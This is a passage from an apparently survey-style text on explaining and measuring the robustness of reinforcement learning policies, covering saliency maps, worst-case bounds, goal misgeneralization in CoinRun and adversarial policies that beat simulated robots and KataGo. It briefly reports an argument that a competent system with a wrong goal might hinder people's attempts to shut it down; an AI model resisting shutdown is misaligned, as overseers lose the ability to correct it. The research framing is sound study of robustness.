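The Shapley value, from game theory, takes such combinations into account. It is the average change a feature makes to the output when we reveal the features one by one, taken over every possible order. If we reveal A first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If we reveal B first, B raises the output and A adds nothing. Each sensor therefore gets a value of ½. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a vehicle turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance on a road sign, and otherwise chooses at random.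 Hiding one changes nothing, hiding both cuts the probability of a right turn from 1 to 0.5, and each gets a Shapley value of 0.25.

But Shapley values don't show whether one sensor can back up the other. If a policy brakes in proportion to the average of A and B, each sensor also has a value of ½, yet the policy loses half its braking when one sensor fails.

Sobol indices avoid the zeros because they include moments when only one sensor reports an obstacle. If each sensor reports an obstacle 10% of the time, independently of the other, each has an index of about 0.47. But two sensors that watch the same road are not independent. If they always agree, each index is 1, and the supposed shares of the variance add up to 200%.

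Testing combinations of features also takes a lot of computation. An Atari input contains about 398 million pairs of pixels, and exact Shapley values require evaluating every subset of features, so researchers estimate them from samples. They must also decide what values the hidden features might have had, and Beechey and colleagues describe two common conventions for this. Drawing hidden features independently of the visible ones can produce impossible combinations, such as a speedometer reading of 100 km/h in a parked car. Drawing them from situations that match the visible features avoids this, but it can credit a feature that the policy never uses, because that feature is correlated with one the policy does use.

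Redundancy of this kind also occurs in trained systems. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to move a simulated arm and press one of four coloured buttons. When the buttons stayed in the same places, the policies relied more on the arm's joint angles and forces than on vision. Policies trained with moving buttons depended significantly more on the image of the buttons, though they performed much worse at this harder task. Redundancy can also occur inside a network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes cases in which researchers disable part of a network and the network's behaviour stays the same because other parts compensate.

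### Do importance maps show real dependence?

Researchers often display the pixel scores as a heat map, called a saliency map or importance map, and use it to explain what an agent is doing. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on such maps about reinforcement learning agents, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

The strongest evidence for the maps comes from tests that plant a dependence and check whether the maps reveal it. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that indicated an expert agent's most likely action, then trained agents to imitate the expert, with random hints for the control agents. The two kinds of agent played so similarly that Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell them apart by watching, but the maps clearly showed which ones depended on the hints. Of 31 students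 asked which agent had the more robust strategy, 35.5% chose the control agent before seeing the maps and 58.1% chose it afterward. Planted shortcuts provide a known right answer, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes about similar tests on text classifiers. But the hints were an unusually strong and simple cue, so this result doesn't show that the maps can reveal subtler dependences.

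A map can also look convincing when it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. Maps of plain derivatives changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector. A bird was still visible in the integrated gradients map after they had randomised several blocks of layers.

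*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result of this test depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version in which only one of several objects determines the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common measure of similarity between maps, because patterns from the image can survive the randomisation and keep the score misleadingly high. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect a method but doesn't prove that it is unreliable.

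Huber and colleagues ran the randomisation test on Atari agents, and most of the removal methods did well. The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues did worse because its maps depended little on the network's final layer, which most directly affects the action. The problem largely disappeared when Huber and colleagues measured the change for only the chosen action instead of all actions together.

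Atrey and colleagues tested the explanations using versions of Atari games in which they could move objects or change the score. These changes produce images the game could generate, unlike blurring or blacking out a patch. Maps of a Breakout agent highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent aimed at gaps. But when the researchers moved the whole pattern of bricks sideways, the highlighting became weaker or stronger depending on where the gap was. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, moving an enemy closer to the player didn't make the enemy more prominent on the map.

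In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, the displayed score was often as prominent as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, for instance by resetting it to zero every few steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, so the agent depended on the score, as the maps suggested. But the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in the score's prominence, with correlations between 0.041 and 0.274. This may be partly because the maps measure effects on the network's immediate outputs, while the reward depends on everything that happens afterwards.

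More recent work uses the maps in a more limited way. Beylier and colleagues added up the scores for each object and compared agents on the same images, so that an object's size or sharp edges would affect every agent's map alike. In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60% of the total for agents trained with DQN and its variant QR-DQN, but only about 20% for agents trained with A2C and PPO. When the researchers recoloured the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents were unaffected. Recolouring the score display and the wall harmed none of the agents.

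This is good evidence that maps can help predict which agents are vulnerable, since it comes from ten agents per algorithm and the difference in the maps appeared with four ways of computing them. Beylier and colleagues nevertheless say that maps alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature. For example, the bricks still had a fifth of the importance for agents that recolouring did not harm, and those agents may respond to where the bricks are and not to their colour. Maps are a reasonable way to choose which features to test, but testing a feature requires changing it and measuring the return.

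### What should a policy respond to?

Even a perfect measure of sensitivity would show only which features a policy responds to, not whether it should. A policy that always steers straight ahead has zero sensitivity to every feature, but it can't follow a bend in the road. We know from the task that a lane-keeping policy should respond to the car's position in the lane and not to shadows, but we can't learn this from the network.

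Low sensitivity to a feature is sometimes a fault. Greydanus and colleagues found that some partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents hardly responded to the ghosts, which the player has to avoid. Being caught did not lower their score, so they had little incentive to respond. A robot policy that ignores its written instructions has the same fault. High sensitivity to the hint pixels is a fault only because nobody expects hints in a normal game.

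Their Pong agent is harder to judge. It beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, yet as the ball approached, its action depended on little except the position of its own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move in a completely predictable way, so the agent can win with a fixed sequence of moves. Low sensitivity to the ball doesn't hurt the agent against that opponent, but the agent would probably miss against one that plays differently. Whether its low sensitivity is a strength or a weakness therefore depends on which opponents belong in the shift set.

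## When low sensitivity guarantees performance under shift

For some shift sets, low sensitivity guarantees that a policy or model's worst case is close to its average, but for others it makes no difference. The simplest results take a fixed model with loss ℓ(x) in each situation x and give the rate at which its worst-case average loss rises as the shift set grows from the training distribution alone to a small ball around it.

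### Moving situations

In a Wasserstein ball, an imaginary opponent can move each observation a little. Suppose the opponent moves observation x by z(x), and the root-mean-square movement can be at most δ. If ℓ′ is the slope of the loss, the loss at x changes by about ℓ′(x)z(x), so the average loss rises by about

E[ ℓ′(x) z(x) ] ≤ √E[ℓ′(x)²] · √E[z(x)²] ≤ δ · √E[ℓ′(x)²]

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two sides are equal if the opponent moves each observation in proportion to the slope there, so the limit is attainable and

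worst-case loss ≈ E[ℓ(x)] + δ · √E[ℓ′(x)²]

With several features, the size of the gradient replaces the slope. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves this for a broad class of losses. *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) extends it to models that can adapt to the worst case.

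The loss 10x² from the earlier example has slope 0 at x = 0 and 20 at x = 1, where 10% of the observations lie, so its root-mean-square slope is 6.32. For δ = 0.1, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 1.63, compared with the exact 1.73. For δ = 0.01, it gives 1.063, compared with 1.064.

How the formula combines the slopes depends on how we limit the movement. If no observation can move more than δ, as in the Atari studies, the formula uses the plain average of the slope's size. This average is 2 in the example, so the formula predicts 1.20 for δ = 0.1, while the exact figure is 1.30. If the limit applies to the average movement, the formula uses the steepest slope, which is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The slope of the loss 10x² grows without bound, which is why the worst case was unbounded under that limit.

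The approximation requires a small radius and a gradient that doesn't change too abruptly. If the gradient is Lipschitz, Gao and colleagues' error term shrinks in proportion to δ². In the example, the error is exactly 10δ².

For some linear models, the formula is exact at every radius. One example is the lane-keeping policy that steers by −2y − θ, scored by its average absolute difference from a human driver's steering angle. By Gao and colleagues' theorem, if δ limits the average movement, the worst-case error exceeds the average error by δ times the policy's sensitivity, measured by its Lipschitz constant of 2.24. For δ = 0.1, an average error of 0.5 degrees becomes a worst-case error of about 0.72 degrees.

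How we measure a movement across many features also matters. Recall the policy whose output is a weighted sum of 28,224 pixels, with every weight 0.01 or −0.01:

| Measure of how far an image moves | Matching sensitivity | Value for this policy |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any pixel | Sum of the weights' sizes | 282 |
| Straight-line (Euclidean) distance | Root of the sum of squared weights | 1.68 |
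| Total change over all pixels | Largest single weight | 0.01 |

The sensitivity to a single pixel describes the worst case only if the opponent has a fixed total to spend across the whole image.

The gradient in these formulas is the gradient of the loss, which can be large even when the policy is insensitive. Low sensitivity to position helps when observations are wrong, but it hurts when the shift calls for a different action. For example, suppose the right steering angle is −2y − θ and the loss is the distance from that angle. If a faulty sensor reports a position 0.1 metres off, the right angle stays the same. A policy that calculates the angle from the reported position then steers 0.2 degrees wrong, while one that always steers straight ahead does no worse than before. If the car really is 0.1 metres further from the centre, the right angle changes too, so the first policy still makes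 no error and the second is off by a further 0.2 degrees.

Retraining a model to reduce the gradient of its loss may achieve little, even where that gradient matters. Bartl and colleagues prove that if a model already minimises the average loss, retraining it for the worst case in a small ball of radius δ lowers the worst-case loss only by an amount that shrinks faster than δ. Sensitivity is more useful for choosing between models. If several share the lowest average loss, the one with the smallest gradient has the lowest worst-case loss in a small enough ball.

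*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) adds the term in δ², under stronger conditions. It also covers sequences of events in which the opponent can't use knowledge of the future. For example, suppose the loss is the product of two independent, standard normal gusts of wind. An opponent who knows both gusts in advance can raise the average loss by about 1.41δ. One who must alter the first gust before seeing the second can raise it by only about δ, because the effect of altering the first gust averages to zero over the possible second gusts. The ordinary gradient formula can therefore be too pessimistic for a policy that meets events one at a time.

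### Reweighting situations

In a KL ball, the opponent can change only how often each situation occurs. The most harmful way to do this is to multiply the probability of each situation by a factor proportional to e^(tℓ(x)), for some number t. For small t, this raises the average loss by about t·Var(ℓ), at the cost of a KL divergence of about t²·Var(ℓ)/2. If the divergence can be at most η, then t is about √(2η/Var(ℓ)) and

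worst-case loss ≈ E[ℓ(x)] + √( 2η · Var(ℓ) )

This expansion comes from *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013). It contains no gradient because the KL divergence does not depend on how close situations are to each other. In the example, the variance of the loss is 9, so for η = 0.01 the formula gives 1.42, compared with the exact 1.45. Bartl and colleagues point out that the expansion fails for losses with heavy tails, whereas the gradient formula needs much weaker conditions on the tails.

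We can separate the two effects by comparing three losses on the same observations, 0 and 1. All three average 1.0. The increases in the last two columns are first-order estimates, and the Wasserstein limit applies to the root-mean-square movement.

| Loss | Values at 0 and 1 | Slopes at 0 and 1 | Increase, Wasserstein ball (δ = 0.1) | Increase, KL ball (η = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x² | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
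| 0 below x = 0.5, otherwise 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1 + sin(2πx) | 1 and 1 | 6.3 and 6.3 | 0.63 | 0 |

Whether a steep loss means a bad worst case therefore depends on the type of shift set. The gradient matters if a camera starts to produce slightly darker images, but if it rains more often next year, the effect depends on how much worse the policy does in rain than in dry weather.

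The second loss also shows that a gradient can be a poor guide at larger radii. With a root-mean-square movement of δ = 0.1, the opponent can move 4% of the probability from 0 to the step at 0.5, which raises the average loss by 0.4 even though both slopes are zero. For δ = 0.01, the increase is only 0.004.

A version of the KL approach is common in control theory. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) describes an opponent who can change the random noise in a system in any way, but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence. The worst case is then the "entropic risk measure", which is roughly the average return minus a multiple of its variance when the penalty on risk is small. Enders, Harrison and Schiffer (2024), in *Risk-Sensitive Soft Actor-Critic for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning under Distribution Shifts*, trained policies on this objective in a grid world that stands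 in for problems such as inventory control. The policies were more robust to shifts than those from the standard algorithm, and did no worse under training conditions. The objective has no term for the policy's sensitivity to its inputs.

### Observation perturbations and lost return

A policy's return is harder to analyse than a one-off loss, because a wrong action also affects everything that follows. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial Markov decision process for this purpose. When the true state is s, an opponent shows the policy some other state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), for instance all states within the sensor's margin of error. The policy acts on ŝ, but the environment responds from s. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case return from s satisfies

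V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

In a robust Markov decision process, the opponent instead chooses the transition probabilities, and the policy sees the true state. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the two settings, since papers call both robust reinforcement learning.

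Zhang and colleagues illustrate their process with three states and two actions, where the right action earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99. Without the opponent, the best policy has a return of 100 from every state. If the opponent can disguise any state as any other, that policy always picks the wrong action and gets 0. A policy that picks at random gets 50 with or without the opponent, because its choice doesn't depend on the observed state. A policy that always picks the first action gets 100 from two of the states and 0 from the third. No policy is best from every state, so choosing one requires deciding which starting states matter more.

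Their main theorem for a fixed policy bounds the return that the opponent can take away:

lost return ≤ α · D, where α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R

R is the largest possible size of a reward. D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at a true state and at any permitted disguise of that state. For example, a change from 70% left and 30% right to 60% left and 40% right gives a distance of 0.1.

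For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 9,900) = 19,802. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so no policy can lose more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.0101, meaning that no perturbation shifts more than about one percentage point of probability between actions.

A short derivation shows why the constant is so large. At each step, the perturbation changes the action with probability at most D. Changing one action lowers the return by at most 200, the whole range of returns. The discounted weights of the steps sum to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 100, so the lost return is at most 100 × 200 × D = 20,000D. In general the constant is 2R/(1 − γ)². The published constant is about 1% smaller. It is slightly too small because the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term.

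A cliff road example shows both the error in the published constant and how little the bound can be improved. A car on the road earns 1 point per step, and a car that goes over the edge loses 1 point per step forever, starting with the step on which it falls. If perturbations make the policy steer over the edge with probability D at each step, it loses 20,000D/(1 + 99D) points. For D = 0.00001 the loss is 0.1998, slightly more than the 0.1980 that the published constant allows. For D = 0.01 the policy loses about 100 points, half the maximum possible loss.

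If a barrier runs along the edge, a wrong action loses 2 points and the car keeps going. With the same D of 0.01, the policy then loses only 2 points. Its sensitivity is the same on both roads, but it loses 50 times as much return without the barrier. A much tighter guarantee would have to use information about the environment, in particular whether the policy can recover from a mistake.

The requirement on D is also strict for policies with continuous actions. Suppose a policy adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree to its steering angle. If a perturbation moves the average angle by a small amount d, the total variation distance is about 0.4d, so d has to stay below about 0.025 degrees. For the policy that steers by −2y − θ, that corresponds to a position error of 1.3 centimetres. If a policy has no noise, the distance is 0 when no permitted perturbation changes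 its action, and the policy loses no performance. Otherwise the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous.

Zhang and colleagues use the theorem mainly to justify penalising changes in the policy's output during training. For policies with random actions, their penalty is based on the KL divergence between the action probabilities with and without the perturbation. This divergence limits the total variation distance D, since D ≤ √(KL/2). Ensuring that D is below 0.01 this way requires a divergence below 0.0002 at every state and for every permitted perturbation. They sometimes use a gradient-based search for the worst perturbation, but the search may miss it, so a small penalty doesn't prove that D is small. Their other method, convex relaxation, gives an upper limit on the change but takes more computation. SA-DDQN, an Atari agent in Korkmaz's experiments, comes from this line of work.

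### Changed dynamics

Ice and cross-winds change the transition probabilities and leave the observations correct. We can derive a bound for such shifts from the equation for a fixed policy's value. Let V(s) be its expected return from state s under the original transition law P, and let Ṽ(s) be its expected return under a new law P̃, with the same reward for each state and action. Then

V − Ṽ = γ(P − P̃)V + γP̃(V − Ṽ)

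where PV means the average of V over the next state. The second term on the right is at most γ times the largest gap between V and Ṽ. Moving it to the left gives

largest gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · largest difference between PV and P̃V

If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, the average of V can differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance W between the two laws, with the limit on average movement. Zhu and colleagues describe the same link between transport distances and errors in value. The result is

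lost return ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · L · W

L measures how steeply the value varies with the state. The guarantee does not depend directly on how much the action varies with the observation. This sensitivity can affect L indirectly, and increasing it can make L smaller.

For example, suppose a car receives a penalty at each step equal to its distance from the lane centre in metres, and γ is 0.9. One policy ignores the car's position, so any offset remains. Another corrects half of the offset at each step. The total discounted penalty for a one-metre offset is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10 under the first policy, so L is 10. Under the second, it is 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1.82. A steady cross-wind then pushes the car 5 centimetres to the left at every step, so W is 0.05. If the car starts from the centre, the bound on the loss is 9 × 10 × 0.05 = 4.5 for the first policy and 0.82 for the second.

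Those are also the exact losses in this example. The policy with zero sensitivity to position loses more than five times as much as the one that responds to it. If the wind stops and the camera's position readings are off by 5 centimetres instead, the policy that ignores position loses nothing and the other loses 0.41.

### Penalties that stand in for an opponent

Training against an opponent is slow because each update requires a search for the worst case. Sometimes a penalty, or regulariser, gives exactly the same answer. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves this for opponents who change the rewards. If the opponent can move the vector of action rewards in state s by a Euclidean distance of at most α, the worst-case value of a policy π equals its ordinary value with α‖π(s)‖ subtracted from the reward at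 each step. Here ‖π(s)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. With two actions and α = 0.1, a policy that always takes the same action can lose 0.1 per step, while one that chooses evenly can lose only about 0.071 because the opponent has to split the change between both rewards.

If the transition probabilities can also change, Derman and colleagues add a second penalty, proportional to γ‖V‖‖π(s)‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of the value function. When evaluating a policy on a 5-by-5 grid, their method got the same values as the standard robust method in 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8.

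The method is fast, but its convergence proof requires the radius of the transition set to be below (1 − γ)/(γ√n), where n is the number of states. For γ = 0.99, that is about 0.002 with 25 states and 0.0001 with 10,000. The set also includes "transition laws" whose probabilities don't add up to 1, so the second penalty applies even when every state has the same value and no real change in the dynamics could reduce the return.

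The penalties don't cover wrong observations either, because each is computed from the action probabilities in one state at a time, without comparing them with those in similar states. Suppose a policy goes left with probability 0.9 in one state and 0.1 in a nearly identical one. In both states, it has the same ‖π(s)‖ as a policy that goes left with probability 0.9 in each. But if an opponent can swap the two observations, D is 0.8 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

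Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning has the same gap. It rewards a policy for the entropy, or randomness, of its actions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) give an example in which a simulated robot pushes a puck to a goal. The ordinary policy always uses the same route and almost always hits an obstacle added after training. The maximum-entropy policy has learned many routes and often gets around the obstacle.

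Eysenbach and Levine prove that this kind of training maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of changed dynamics. The set is at least as large as the policy's total entropy over an episode, so weighting entropy more heavily widens the guarantee. But to be robust for a reward r, the policy has to train on a different, more pessimistic reward, based on the logarithm of r and the randomness of the environment. This reward can be hard to calculate without a good model of the dynamics. Derman and colleagues call the link to changed dynamics weak and object that the analysis treats changes in rewards and dynamics separately, so it may not hold against an opponent who changes both. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a later version of their work, still counts only four earlier papers that connect regularisation and robustness in reinforcement learning.

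Extra randomness also lowers performance when the environment stays the same. In Enders and colleagues' grid world, policies trained with a larger entropy bonus were more robust to shifts than those trained to avoid variance, but did worse under training conditions. In a weighted average of the two scores, the policies trained to avoid variance did better when performance under training conditions had at least 37% of the weight.

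## Cases where a policy has one kind of robustness and lacks the other

Low sensitivity guarantees a good worst case only under conditions that everyday arguments leave out. Someone who says of a policy "its output hardly changes, so it is robust" relies on four premises:

1. The policy performs well under training conditions.
2. Its output hardly changes under the changes that somebody tested.
3. The right output hardly changes under them either.
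4. The shift set contains only changes of the kind tested.

If all four are true, the policy keeps doing roughly the right thing under every shift in the set, so its return stays high unless small errors lower it as much as they do on the cliff road.

The simplest counterexample is a constant policy, such as one that always steers straight ahead. On a straight road, if the car starts in the middle of the lane and points along it, the policy drives perfectly, and no altered image can make it do worse. But on a gentle bend with a radius of 430 metres, the correct steering output is different, so the car's wheels cross the line after about 27 metres.

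The opposite argument is "its output depends strongly on this feature, so it is fragile". This also needs four premises:

1. The output changes a lot when the feature changes.
2. Some shift in the set changes the feature.
3. The right output does not change with it.
4. The resulting errors cost the policy a lot of return.

Some of the Breakout agents that Beylier and colleagues tested lost nearly all their reward when the bricks changed colour. The original game always draws the bricks in the same colours, so the agents' dependence on colour does no harm if the shift set contains only that game.

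The policy that steers a car by −2y − θ depends strongly on the car's position in the lane, which changes whenever the wind blows. The argument fails here because the right steering angle changes with the car's position. With a less sensitive policy the car would drift further, although too much sensitivity can make it swerve from side to side.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always against the wall at the right end of the level.

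Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agents sometimes picked up the coin anyway, because it often lay in their path. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple policy that moved and jumped to the right at random. They think the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The paper promotes a company's own training method, which a weak baseline would make look better, but the result agrees with what Langosco and colleagues saw.

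Langosco and colleagues also measured how much the network's value estimate responded to the coin, using 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The agent's actions did not follow its value estimate either. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the value estimate was highest just before it. The actions fitted the goal of moving right, even though the value estimate fitted the goal of reaching the wall.

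Moving the coin hardly changes what this agent does, so it would look very robust in a test of sensitivity to the coin's position. But the right actions change when the coin moves, so the agent's fault is that it responds too little to the coin.

Varying the coin's position during training improves the agent's worst-case performance by making it more sensitive to that position, since it has to respond to where the coin is to collect it wherever it lies. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the trained agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

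Other tasks need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.

Sometimes the training doesn't determine which feature the agent should respond to. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers offered the agent a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. It was sensitive to colour and insensitive to shape, although nothing in its training had made colour more important.

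### Lost competence and wrong goals

*2-D Robustness*, a short note by Mikulik (2019), argues that robustness needs two dimensions, one for whether a system stays competent in new situations and one for whether it still pursues the intended goal. The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is still competent but pursues the wrong goal, while an agent that falls into the first pit has lost its competence. Both get a low return, so their worst-case scores don't distinguish the two failures.

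Mikulik considers competent pursuit of the wrong goal more dangerous in general than confusion, because a capable enough system might, for example, hinder people's attempts to shut it down. More competence in new situations is therefore not always an improvement, and we might prefer some systems to be completely confused.

Mikulik admits that there is no obvious way to measure the two dimensions. Readers of the note also questioned the distinction, since one can describe almost any incompetent behaviour as skilful pursuit of some odd goal. For example, a classifier that mislabels a slightly altered picture of a panda may have lost competence, or it may have the wrong goal. One reader replied that people can often tell the difference in practice, for instance by retraining the system a little and seeing what changes.

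Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether an agent is heading for a particular place or reacting in fixed ways to whatever is in front of it. The test compares how well each explanation predicts the agent's path. They tried it on a 20-by-20 grid with paths built to show each kind of failure. When a path led efficiently to the goal's old position, the test gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the agent was pursuing a goal. When the agent knew only one memorised route and wandered at random off it, the probability was about 7%. However, the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

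In CoinRun, the difference is simpler to describe in terms of which features the agent responds to. It still responds to monsters and obstacles, which keeps it competent, but not to the coin, which defines the goal.

### Training a model to ignore too much

The CoinRun agent learned to ignore the coin by accident. Training for insensitivity can also teach a model to ignore what matters, and the best evidence comes from image classifiers. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) showed that one could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) then found that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary classifiers.

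*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines two kinds of error. A model makes a sensitivity error when a small change to the input changes its answer, although the right answer is still the same. It makes an invariance error when it keeps its answer after a small change that alters the right one.

If the measure of a change's size doesn't match what matters for the task, no limit on that size prevents both errors. For example, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which moved the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A model that ignores every change of that size misses the pineapple, and one that doesn't may react to the noise. A measure that always matched the task would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues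 prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could then classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

One study tested this on handwritten digits, where changing about 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. The researchers altered digits, asked 40 people what they saw, and kept the images where the alteration had changed people's answers. They then compared an ordinary classifier with five built to withstand perturbations.

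| Images | Ordinary model agrees with people | Robust models agree with people |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered digits | 99% | 99% |
| About 25 pixels changed | 80% | 27–58% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0–19% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8–27% |

The ordinary model did best in every altered row, though each of those rows is based on only a few dozen images, and some of the robust models were built for a different kind of change.

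One classifier came with a proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could move its answer away from the original label. The proof is correct, but on 50 digits that a researcher had altered by hand within that limit, the classifier agreed with people only 12% of the time. The alterations had changed the correct label for most of these images, and the proof guaranteed only that the classifier would keep giving the original one.

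Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training can produce such a classifier. Suppose the correct label depends on the sign of a feature x₁, which is always 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and has the same sign as x₁ in 95% of the training data. An opponent who can move each feature by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A classifier that uses x₁ therefore fails against this opponent, while one that uses x₂ is right about 95% of the time. Training against the opponent favours x₂, although x₂ doesn't determine the correct label. The right-hand end of a CoinRun level resembles x₂ because it reliably coincides with the reward in training.

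Changes of 0.3 or 0.4 per pixel are hundreds of times larger than the 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used against Atari policies, which is too small to hide a ball or an enemy. Strictly limiting the size of changes only partly solves the problem. Tramèr and colleagues found that classifiers trained against perturbations of less than 0.1 were already more vulnerable to invariance errors than the ordinary model. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary one. Korkmaz lists this wrong kind of invariance among the concerns about adversarial training for game-playing agents, but the digit results don't show how common it is in policies.

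### Opponents that alter no observations

A policy can also fail when every observation is accurate. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues studied games between simulated humanoid robots. In one, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had learned by playing against a training partner for hundreds of millions of steps. Gleave and colleagues froze its policy and trained a new blocker to beat it, using less than 3% as many steps.

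The new blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without being touched. The new blocker wins 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

The runner falls because of how it responds to its opponent's body. Gleave and colleagues showed this by hiding the opponent, replacing its position in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position. This is a removal test of feature sensitivity, measured in games won. They also retrained the runner against both blockers.

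| Runner | Wins against normal blocker | Wins against fallen blocker | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 14% | 14% |
| Opponent hidden | 22% | 99% | 22% |
| Retrained against both | 43% | about 90% | 43% |

The original runner's sensitivity to its opponent's position helps it against a normal blocker but severely hurts it against the fallen one, so no single sensitivity score could reflect both effects. Hiding the opponent slightly improves the worst case over these two blockers, but the runner then wins only 22% of its normal games, which is too few to count as a success.

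The retrained runner does best on this measure until the set of opponents grows. When Gleave and colleagues trained another blocker against it, the new blocker won at least as often as the first had against the original runner. The new blocker used the more ordinary method of tripping the runner.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against the runner, so the runner copes with most unfamiliar behaviour but fails against behaviour chosen to exploit it. In a football penalty game, by contrast, random and limp opponents won up to half the time.

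These attacks do not alter observations, so a bound on small perturbations, like that of Zhang and colleagues, does not cover them. A runner whose actions no small perturbation could change might still fall over when it sees a blocker on the ground. The premise that the shift set contains only changes of the kind tested fails here, because the opponent is part of the runner's environment and a new opponent changes the transition dynamics.

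Other agents can cause such failures without being hostile. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. A policy trained with copies of itself scored 240 with its usual partner and 4.6 with a partner found by a search for weaknesses. The trained cook moved as if the two would always pass each other clockwise. When its partner didn't do this, each cook waited for the other to get out of the way.

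### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoid robots were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with more skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

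Wang and colleagues trained an adversary with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games against KataGo at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware.

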